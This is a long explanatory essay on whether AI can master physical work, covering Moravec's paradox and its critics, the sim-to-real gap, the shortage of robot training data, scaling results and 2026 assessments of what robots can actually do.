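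One reader objected that physical skill also varies enormously, as Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players show. Another replied that gymnastics and basketball are new, and that old activities such as running are the proper test. The fastest marathon takes about 2 hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about 9, or 4.5 times as long. The best chess players would still beat an ordinary person who had 4.5 times as long to think. But finishing times and chess results have no common scale, so a forecaster can't say which gap is wider.

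Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, combined Moravec's paradox with three other factors, including how much training data exists, to score how exposed about 19,000 tasks from US jobs are to automation. Management and science scored highest, and construction, agriculture and maintenance scored lowest. Language models did the scoring by applying the theory to task descriptions, so the ranking doesn't test whether the theory is right.

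### Narayanan's selection-effect criticism

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. The result would depend on which tasks go into the sample.

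Narayanan sorts tasks into a two-by-two table by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Some, such as playing soccer, are easy for people and hard for AI, while others, such as searching the web, are hard for people and easy for AI. Researchers pay attention to both kinds because soccer is a good test of progress and web search makes money. A third group, which includes judging how bright an image is and playing tic-tac-toe, is easy for both. Programmers solve thousands of these problems, but few people notice. The last group, which includes predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts, is hard for both and attracts little serious work because there is little progress to report. Looking only at the first two groups makes human and machine difficulty appear opposed, whether or not they are across all tasks.

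Erdil's signal, the gap between typical and best performers, is also unreliable for tasks that are easy for both people and machines. Nearly everyone can tell which of two pictures is brighter, so the gap is tiny and the signal predicts late automation, but computers have been able to do this for decades. Erdil presents the gap as one signal among many, and it can help only with tasks that programmers haven't already found easy to automate.

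The set of tasks that are hard for both people and machines changes over time. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an earlier essay that makes the same criticism, included protein folding and the travelling salesman problem in that set. For most practical purposes, AlphaFold and modern route-finding programs mean that neither is still hard for machines, so a claim about what is hard for AI should say what date it applies to.

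Several studies from 2026 come closer to the test Narayanan asks for, though all their tasks are digital. The most direct, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026), gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. It measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Among puzzles of the same type, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. But across all 100 puzzles the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

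This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox but depends mostly on two of the five types, arithmetic and mazes. Without them, the overall correlation might well have been positive. Wang and colleagues' study therefore supports Narayanan's point about selection, even though its results show the pattern he doubts.

Other researchers chose different tasks and found that tasks harder for people are mostly harder for machines too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long tasks that people do on a computer. Of the tasks expected to take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, compared with 44% of those expected to take under 30 minutes. But only 11% of these short tasks were easy for the agents, so a task that is easy for people can still be hard for a machine. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children on six cognitive tasks and again found a positive relationship,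 although the models scored very low on mental rotation (imagining how an object would look if turned).

*Artificial Effort* (2026) also found weak visual skills in language models. It gave them tedious exercises that economists use in experiments. The models got every addition right but did badly at exercises such as counting the zeros in an image, which people find less demanding than addition. So part of Moravec's pattern appears even in tasks done entirely on a computer, and the pattern can't be entirely due to the difficulty of handling physical objects.

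Narayanan has a separate objection to the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked out how to stack blocks by following explicit rules, but they failed outside such closed settings. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate ability that a machine could learn without the older skills it depends on. Language models are evidence against this suspicion, since they learned to reason largely from text, without physical experience of their own, although people with such experience wrote that text.

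### The computer vision precedent

Recognizing objects was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox. The skill evolved long ago and nearly everyone has it, but computers were poor at it for decades. Their performance rose dramatically around 2012. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind this breakthrough in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. They lacked fast graphics chips, which they didn't begin using for AI until much later. A forecaster in 2010 could not have used the paradox to predict that computers would soon get much better at recognizing objects.

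Data mattered as well. Zador mentions a vision system that learned from more than ten million labelled examples, about as many as a child would get by asking a question every second for nearly four months. Engineers used a less efficient method than the brain's and trained it on far more labelled pictures, which the web made easy to collect, so they didn't have to discover how the brain learns to see. This fits Erdil's account, in which enough data can make up for a worse algorithm, but it also means an ability that took a long time to evolve can still be quick to automate.

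Physical Intelligence, which builds AI models for robots, thinks the same will happen with movement. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a shortage of data. People don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, so a language model can't learn it from the web. The company has an interest in this view, but it also compared models with and without earlier training on robot data. After further training on each household chore, the model with that earlier training succeeded in about half of attempts, while the one without it never succeeded.

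Benjie Holson, who had proposed the chores as a challenge, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as turning a key to require a sense of force. People who know robots well can therefore misjudge which physical tasks are hard, and a general rule about old and new skills helps them little.

### Both authors against the record of 2026

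Erdil's list, published in December 2024, has held up well in mathematics. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could do a plumber's job. In software, METR's pilot study fits his forecast, though it measured how AI affected the work of human programmers, not whether it could replace them. These results don't test his forecasts about novels, music or senior management.

The success is weaker support for his theory than it looks. In 2024 language models could already write code and robots were clumsy, so anyone who extended the trend would have made much the same list. Proving theorems and writing programs also have plenty of training data and results that a computer can check, and either fact would explain their early automation without evolution. A better test would be work that is new in evolutionary terms but hard to check, such as running a company. Erdil expected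 AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly because good data is scarce, so even that test wouldn't separate the explanations cleanly.

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI was still far from replacing experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research, and he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The Riemann proof is hard to reconcile with the second claim, at least in mathematics, since nobody had managed a proof in 167 years. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended fields, because nothing like Lean can check a legal argument. Narayanan suggested that a lack of such checks might be what limits AI's reasoning. If so, mathematics should be among the first fields where AI surpasses experts.

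Evidence from work that is harder to check is mixed. The leading models' failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees supports Narayanan's view. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects counts against it, since a limit inherent in open-ended work should have slowed that rise. However, the projects include drawings and animations as well as reasoning, so the rise doesn't settle whether such a limit exists in law or science.

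Narayanan's warning about robots is harder to test. He said that a breakthrough could come at any time and that the paradox falsely reassures people who assume otherwise. A year of slow progress would not refute his warning. He also conceded that he might be wrong in the same way about reasoning.

### An order without dates

At most, the paradox gives forecasters a rough order in which AI will master tasks, with abstract reasoning with plenty of data coming first and skilled manual work later. The order has exceptions, such as object recognition, and it doesn't support the version of the objection that says AI can never master physical work. Moravec expected machines to master even the tasks hardest for them within half a century.

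The order in which machines master tasks also doesn't show how long the wait between them will be. A gap of three years between theorem proving and plumbing would fit that order as well as a gap of forty. Lambert (2023) points out in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that the paradox is based on observation rather than theory. The observation that robots lag behind can't be used to calculate when they will catch up.

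Moravec based his forecasts on computing power. By comparing the retina with computer vision programs, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second, which he expected home computers to reach before 2030. The estimate was reasonable, and by Erdil's figures a single H100, a chip used to train AI, is already in the brain's range. Robotics progressed more slowly than he predicted. In 1991 he expected the robots of 2000 to 2010, though limited to rigid programs, to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he still thought that machines programmable for almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010. He had expected clearly superhuman reasoning programs in about 2030, some twenty years after the robot cooks, which is the reverse of the order his paradox suggests.

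## Simulation, data and feedback: why some skills are learned faster than others

AI has improved fastest at work where each attempt takes little time and material, a program can check the results, and people have already stored examples. Programming has all three advantages, but each attempt at plumbing takes a real pipe and several minutes, somebody has to look for the leak, and hardly anyone has recorded what plumbers' hands do.

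The argument about simulation, data and feedback is the most specific form of the objection's second premise, that physical tasks lack the features behind AI's digital success. AI can learn a skill without all of these features. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself. It had no human games to copy, but its own games were quick to play and easy to score. Language models, by contrast, first learned to write from a vast amount of text that nobody had scored.

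### Practice in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. Figure used it to teach its humanoid robots to walk, and Kai Williams explained the method in a September 2026 article for the newsletter Understanding AI. Engineers first build a virtual copy of the robot in a physics simulator, a program that calculates how bodies move under gravity and other forces. The robot's controller, a neural network, at first sends almost random commands to the joints. The simulator calculates the result, usually a fall, and another program awards points for useful behaviour such as moving forward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make higher-scoring commands more likely. After millions of attempts the virtual robot can walk, and the engineers copy the network into a real robot.

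A computer can run many virtual robots at once, so Figure simulated years of practice in a few hours. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training a later whole-body controller in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. That controller also had over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement to imitate, so it didn't have to learn everything from scratch.

Trial and error works only if some trials succeed. Suppose a robot must make ten correct moves in a row to drive in a nail, and at first it gets each move right one time in ten. It would then succeed about once in ten billion attempts, so a program that rewards only finished work would almost never give a reward. Developers can also reward steps along the way, such as touching the hammer and lifting it. The robot could then learn each move after about ten tries, but developers have to design new rewards for each task.

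Williams describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers taught a simulated hand to hammer. The hand learned nothing when they rewarded only success. When they also rewarded partial progress, it learned in 50 hours, though its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

### Walking, hammering and proving theorems

A skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot because the simulator only approximates real physics. Roboticists call this loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that differences in the size of this gap explain why AI has advanced so unevenly.

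The gap between simulation and reality is small for walking. Figure's real robot walked with the network trained in the simulator, without further adjustment. Lee takes the explanation from Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot and told Williams that "the floor doesn't do anything." The floor stays still when a robot steps on it, so the simulator mostly has to model the robot's own body accurately. A hammer shifts and twists in the robot's hand, so the simulator also has to calculate all the forces and friction between them. If it gets these slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulator.

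Contact is hard to model because friction depends on microscopic differences between surfaces and objects deform slightly when gripped, as the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg explains in his *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). An error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. The robot can watch the glass and correct its grip, but this feedback helps less than it does with a pinball, because a robot trained in a simulator learned its corrections from the same faulty physics.

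The 2017 experiment is only indirect evidence of the gap between simulation and reality, because the simulated hand never used a real hammer. Williams thinks its awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on one. But training was slow mostly because the first success was hard to find, which would be a problem even in a perfect simulator.

Developers can narrow the gap by varying the simulation. If the terrain and objects change between attempts, the controller has to learn something that works across the whole range, which may include real-world conditions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried this on manipulation, meaning grasping, moving and altering objects. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 environments, and a real robot could then do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate. They didn't attempt cloth, rope, food, liquids or fitting a peg into a hole,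 which they considered beyond today's simulators. Deepak Pathak, who heads the robot company Skild AI, believes enough variety will overcome the gap, but most of the experts Williams interviewed were less optimistic.

Go has almost no gap between training and real use, because practice games follow the same rules as real matches. Programming languages also have exact rules, so what a model learns by running code in training carries over to code it writes for a customer. Mathematics has the same advantage when proofs are written in Lean, because the checker that scores a model's proofs in training can also check its published proofs.

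On this account, the important difference is between tasks that a computer can reproduce accurately and tasks that it can't. Both kinds include digital and physical work:

| | Easy to simulate | Hard to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Go, programming, proofs in Lean | negotiating by email, advising a client |
| Physical | walking, running, dancing | hammering, folding shirts, pouring wine |

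Some physical skills have improved as quickly as digital ones. Understanding AI (2026) reported that the fastest robot at the humanoid robot games in Beijing took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, which is faster than any human has run. But nearly every office profession involves dealing with other people, and nobody can simulate a client who reacts as real clients do. Lee therefore expects AI to change law, sales or architecture more slowly than programming, and doubts that it will massively disrupt such professions in 2027 or 2028.

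An objector who adopts Lee's explanation can't also claim that matter is the obstacle. On that explanation, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that AI can do plumbing, but also that it can run a sales team, which is mostly talk. The explanation has exceptions too. Language models can draft a passable contract, although no simulator can test one, because they learned from contracts written by lawyers. AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly even though its freelance projects need human reviewers. So a large stock of examples, or skills carried over from other work, can sometimes make up for the lack of a simulator.

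### The robot data gap

Robots have far fewer examples to learn from than language models do. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text. According to Williams, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours.

Goldberg puts the difference between the data available to large models and to robots at 100,000 years, the time a person would need to read or view the text and images that large models learn from. When Goldberg wrote, in August 2025, the largest robot dataset that anyone had reported covered about one year. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so 100,000 years of reading without sleep comes to about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is roughly consistent with Potter's figure of tens of trillions for the training data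 of the biggest models.

Most of that data came from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. The robot's cameras and joints record each movement, and a model then learns to predict the next movement from what the robot sees. In a UC Berkeley News interview that appeared in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg complained that eight hours of this tedious work produce only eight hours of data. Each hour also occupies a robot. Operators are clumsy because they often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Physical Intelligence needed 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out.

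The figure of 100,000 years is based on how much data language models use, and robots may need a different amount. Goldberg suspects that they need more, because physical skills are more complex than language. A more efficient learning method might need far less. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 董 reports that Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot estimated the need at around 100 million hours, or 11,400 years. Yao expects robots trained on that much data to understand open-ended instructions and succeed at common household tasks 70 to 80% of the time without special preparation.

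Goldberg argues that general-purpose robots will lag, but he accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce them. Roboticists disagree about how much data alone can do, and six debated the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, alongside Goldberg's editorial.

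### Where new data comes from

Companies now collect robot data in several ways, and each has a weakness. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from August 2026, rates the main ones like this:

| Source | Similarity to the robot's own hardware | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | high | low | low |
| Handheld grippers used by people | moderate | moderate | moderate |
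| Video from body-worn cameras | low | high | high |
| Simulation | moderate | low | high |

Video from body-worn cameras is the cheapest record of real work. In May 2026 a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' baseball caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a deal with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to help build a dataset of human behaviour. YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg says that a flat picture doesn't show exactly how fingers move in three dimensions.

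Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) tested whether a robot can learn from videos of people. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, and only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the videos, along with the positions of the people's hands, roughly doubled the robot's performance across this and three similar tasks. But the gain appeared only in models that had already learned from large and varied robot data, so in this experiment human video could add to robot data but not replace it. Figure got a larger effect with its own dataset of human behaviour. According to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026), Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes with that dataset and 9% without it.

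Robots can also learn the simulator itself. A *learned world model* is a network trained on recordings to predict what will happen after a given action, which lets a robot compare possible actions before it moves. The network can learn the effects of friction from the recordings, so engineers don't have to write down its laws. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that such predictions improve steadily with more training computation. In a simulated kitchen, models with better predictions also planned more successfully, and larger models did better on a real robot that grasped and moved objects. World models make better use of scarce data, but the shortage remains because they still need recordings to learn from.

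Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, and Waymo's robot taxis collect data on every trip. Both companies combine learning with traditional engineering, which made their robots reliable enough for commercial use before they had much data. Pathak calls the general version of this plan a chicken-and-egg problem, because a robot needs data to become useful but has to be useful before anyone will put it to work. Package-sorting robots also collect much less data about other tasks.

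Data collection has sped up enormously since Goldberg's calculation. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a dataset of 270,000 hours, or 31 years, that was growing by 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours. If it doubled its data every year, it would reach Goldberg's figure in about 11 years and Yao's in under eight. However, these hours come mostly from people wearing recording devices, so they aren't equivalent to Goldberg's robot data, and nobody knows how long the doubling could last. Money isn't the obvious limit yet, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* that venture funding had already more than doubled the record set in 2025.

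### Whether more data helps predictably

Language models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computation. If robots do too, the data gap becomes mainly a question of money and time. Generalist, which builds *robot foundation models* (large models that learn from broad data before developers adapt them to particular tasks), found that its models' errors follow a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

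Here L is the error in predicting the next movement, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants that the company fits to each group of tasks. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α. Improvement can be predictable but still slow. If α were 0.1, for instance, each doubling would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

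More general training reduced prediction error on all 16 groups of tasks that Generalist tested. Models with more of this training also succeeded more often in trials on real robots, where the evaluators didn't know which model they were judging. The smallest models, with a billion parameters, stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist concluded that data no longer limits robotics, but it nearly doubled its dataset over the next five months.

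*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) measured success on real tasks, which matters more than prediction error. Researchers trained copies of the same model on identical robot data but different amounts of data from handheld grippers, then tested them in rooms that were not in the training data. The four tasks were storing shoes, packing a bag, organizing a table and tidying a sofa. The model succeeded 26% of the time with no gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. Doubling the gripper data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points. A model twice the size reached 79%.

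These figures also suggest how hard reliability is to achieve. The failure rate fell from 47% at 2,500 hours to 31% at 10,000 and 25% at 20,000, so each doubling of the hours removed about a fifth of the failures. At that rate, reducing failures to 1% would take slightly more than 15 further doublings, for a total of about 800 million hours, or some 92,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's figure by coincidence. Three measurements on four tasks can't support such a long extrapolation, but they do show why steady improvement doesn't guarantee a dependable household robot soon.

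Robots can become reliable with much less data by practicing a particular task. In April 2026 Generalist reported results for its next model, GEN-1, on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Models without general training succeeded 19% of the time on average, the previous model 64%, and GEN-1 99%, after about an hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1's general training used only recordings from devices that people wore, and no robot data. Better training methods also contributed, so the jump from 64% to 99% doesn't measure the effect of data alone. But a company that needs a robot for one repetitive job may be able to train it with an hour of robot data, while a household robot has to cope with rooms and objects it wasn't trained on.

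Other groups have found similar trends. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that performance on real robots improved as the data increased to about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of robot. *Teach and Grow* (2026) cites a broad review in which robot learning improved roughly as a power law across many studies, and large experiments in which varying the conditions often helped more than repeating the same ones. It also notes that these studies measure how a robot improves before deployment or within a single attempt, not how quickly it would keep learning on the job. Most of this research has aimed to make robots more versatile, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) warns that a robot can adapt well to new situations and still lack fine control.

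### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, two companies reported that their robots could learn a new task from a single example. Both used *in-context learning*, in which a model takes an example as part of its input and follows it without further training. Language models do the same when a user shows them one solved problem and asks them to solve another.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds, which people recorded with handheld grippers or on the robot itself. In Generalist's tests on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. This rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model, based on five minutes of data per task. The company says it never trained the model specifically to learn from examples.

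A demonstration recorded in a simulator sometimes worked too, although the model had never trained on simulated data. The simulator probably didn't have to reproduce friction exactly, because the demonstration only had to show the robot what to do, and the model had learned about contact from real recordings. This suggests a way around part of the sim-to-real gap, at least for short tasks.

Skild AI's model, S1, learns a task from a video of a person doing it. It attempts tasks that last up to ten minutes, including potting a plant and cooking pancakes. The robot first tried to pot the plant unaided 11 minutes after recording began. On tasks absent from its training, S1 completed 66% of the steps, while a version that received written instructions instead of a video completed 9%. Both had learned from the same 100,000 hours of data. Skild estimates that the version with written instructions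 would need about 380 teleoperated examples of a new task to do as well as S1 does with one video. With 2,000 examples, that version completed 86% of the steps.

The 66% is the share of steps that S1 completed, not the share of whole tasks. Skild's testers intervened after each failure so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If the steps were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete a ten-step task without help 0.66^10, or 1.6%, of the time. The real figure would be higher if failures cluster in a few difficult steps, but longer tasks would lower it, and the potted plant and the pancakes involved dozens of steps.

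If these results hold for more tasks, companies won't need hours of new data to get a robot started on each job. They would still need the very large datasets that gave the models this ability, and the robots would need more practice on jobs that call for reliability. A company pays for the general dataset only once, however many robots it builds, which weakens the objection that most of the cost has moved there from the individual task.

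## What robots could do in 2026

Most published success rates for robots come from the companies that build them, and outsiders can rarely check the figures, so most people judge robots from videos. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that each test needs either a large simulation or a real robot, and that somebody has to put everything back in place after every attempt. RoboArena, a public ranking, depends on volunteers to compare pairs of robot programs, but some teams often didn't finish their share of the comparisons.

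### Why demonstration videos are weak evidence

A company chooses which attempts the public sees. If its robot succeeds in 1% of attempts and the company films 300, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one success. A viewer would have to see the robot succeed about 300 times in a row to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

Newman adds that a company can arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do, or edit the video to make the robot look faster and more reliable. He links to one very impressive demonstration that has a suspicious number of camera cuts.

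Some demonstrations also rely on a hidden human operator. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks at a company event, and Elon Musk told the guests it was "not a canned video." According to Understanding AI, people were almost certainly controlling the robots remotely. Such a demonstration still shows that the robot's arms and hands can pour a drink when a person controls them.

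Public competitions make these tricks harder to use. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

### Epoch AI's five grades

In February 2026 Epoch AI published an assessment that tried to look past the videos. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each one they collected evidence on reliability, speed, cost and *transfer*, which means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. They counted only robots that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements. Each task then received one of five grades:

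| Grade | Meaning | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 | assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, under severe constraints | 5 | connecting cables inside a PC |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are fairly reliable in controlled settings | 3 | sorting packages |
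| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | 2 | delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and meet safety and quality standards | 2 | picking items in a warehouse |

The top two grades include all three navigation tasks but only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks, warehouse picking. Rivière and Denain needed enough demonstrations or deployments to judge each task, so they left out work that hardly anyone has tried to automate. As a result, the sample probably makes robots look more capable than they are.

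In warehouse picking, a robot has to move objects of different weights and fragility without damaging them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm fixed in one place, adjusts its grip for a book or a bag of sweets and works at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person. Stretch, a robot from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. In interviews, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. These figures don't come from published tests, but Stretch is already sold and used in warehouses, which is better evidence than a video.

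Package sorting is less advanced. Figure published an uncut one-hour video of a humanoid moving parcels between conveyor belts. The robot turned boxes to expose their barcodes and spread out plastic packages so a scanner could read them. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain knew of no customer using it for this job, though they thought it was good enough to start.

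The grade for cable insertion depends heavily on how the task is defined. A robot had to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a cramped computer case, and the computer then had to start. No robot had attempted this. Robots had done better with sockets that were easy to reach. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector successfully every time, taking 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. So a factory can already automate some cable work if the socket is always easy to reach.

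Furniture assembly was still far from solved. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in position while a person put in all the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed specially made handles.

### Household chores and navigation

Of the six household chores, folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest to everyday use. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from another company, DYNA Robotics, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but towels are much simpler to fold than a family's mixed laundry.

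No robot could clean a whole kitchen, although several could do parts of the job. Figure's humanoid loaded plates and glasses into a dishwasher but didn't handle forks or knives. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialized kitchen machines. None had learned new recipes from a few examples. That last finding is becoming outdated, because Skild AI's S1 attempted pancakes in August after seeing one video of a person making them.

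*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. An average like this depends on which chores it includes, since robots that year could fold towels almost perfectly but could barely cook.

Robots were much better at getting around than at handling objects. Rivière and Denain found delivery robots on public streets in Japan, thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, and small submarines that inspect underwater structures at depths of up to 300 metres. They explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also involves no contact forces, and skills learned in simulation carry over more easily to the real world.

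These successes count against a broad version of the materialist objection, because the seabed is a physical environment that nobody has arranged to suit robots. The objection fits the evidence better if it is limited to manipulation in places that keep changing.

### Transfer matters more than speed

Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new tasks and settings is the main bottleneck. In most demonstrations, developers had trained the robot on one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door with a key, but it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Warehouse operators can work around poor transfer by keeping the shelves and lighting the same, but households can't, because people buy new pans and move the furniture.

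In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that Understanding AI visited in May, a robot from the company Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Because its skills transferred poorly to new items, the company had to train it on every new product, which it said took five minutes. That is manageable for a pharmacy that adds a few products a week, but nobody would want to do it for every object in a house.

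Robots have become better at transferring skills to new settings since February, as Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes showed. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that his company has basically solved the problem of unfamiliar backgrounds. Other changes are still hard. Florence gave the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles.

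Epoch considers speed a smaller problem, although robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is only 2.5 times as long as an eight-hour shift, so a business with slower robots would need more than one to replace each worker. Speed matters less in homes, where someone who is out all day doesn't mind if the laundry takes an extra half hour. Speed has also improved. Generalist's GEN-1 model completes its tasks about three times faster than earlier systems, according to figures quoted in *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*.

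### The Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who worked at Google X and is now at OpenAI, was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games, because people mostly want robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he proposed his own contest. Holson (2025), in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, set 15 tasks in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
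|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | push door with a round knob | self-closing push door | self-closing pull door |
| Laundry | fold an inside-out T-shirt | turn a sock inside out | hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | clean a window | make a peanut butter sandwich | use a key |
| Fingertips | roll up matched socks | use a dog-waste bag | peel an orange |
| Wet work | wipe a counter | wash peanut butter off the robot's hand | wash a greasy pan |

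The robot had to work without human control, shown in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He chose the tasks by asking what robots lacked. At that time, they generally had no sense of touch, little finger control and a precision of only 1 to 3 centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, but he expected it to need better hands to use a key or fasten a dress-shirt button.

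The robotics group IHMC won the first medal within weeks, when its robot got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. In December, about three and a half months after the contest began, Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing ten of the tasks. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11, but that total appears to include the orange, which the robot could peel only with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence didn't count it, because the rules forbade tools. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He also shortened his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

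The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and, counting partial progress, completed 72% of the work. Almost all the tasks took them four to ten times as long as they would take a person. Physical Intelligence had collected separate data for each task, usually less than nine hours, and Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail. But the company had done this as a side project and hadn't used its own method for making robots more reliable through practice, so it could have done better than 52%.

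Two of the gold tasks had been physically impossible for Physical Intelligence's robots, because their gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange by itself. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange with its hands in April 2026. The robot also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and sock tasks.

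In January, Holson (2026) had already published a harder list of 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some require quick movement, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail or throwing a yo-yo. Others require finer control, such as opening a granola bar, turning to page 67 of a paperback or sorting a hand of playing cards. A robot also has to put a cover on a duvet, carry a coffee table through a door with a person, and take the trash to the curb. Holson dropped the rule against sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies follow it.

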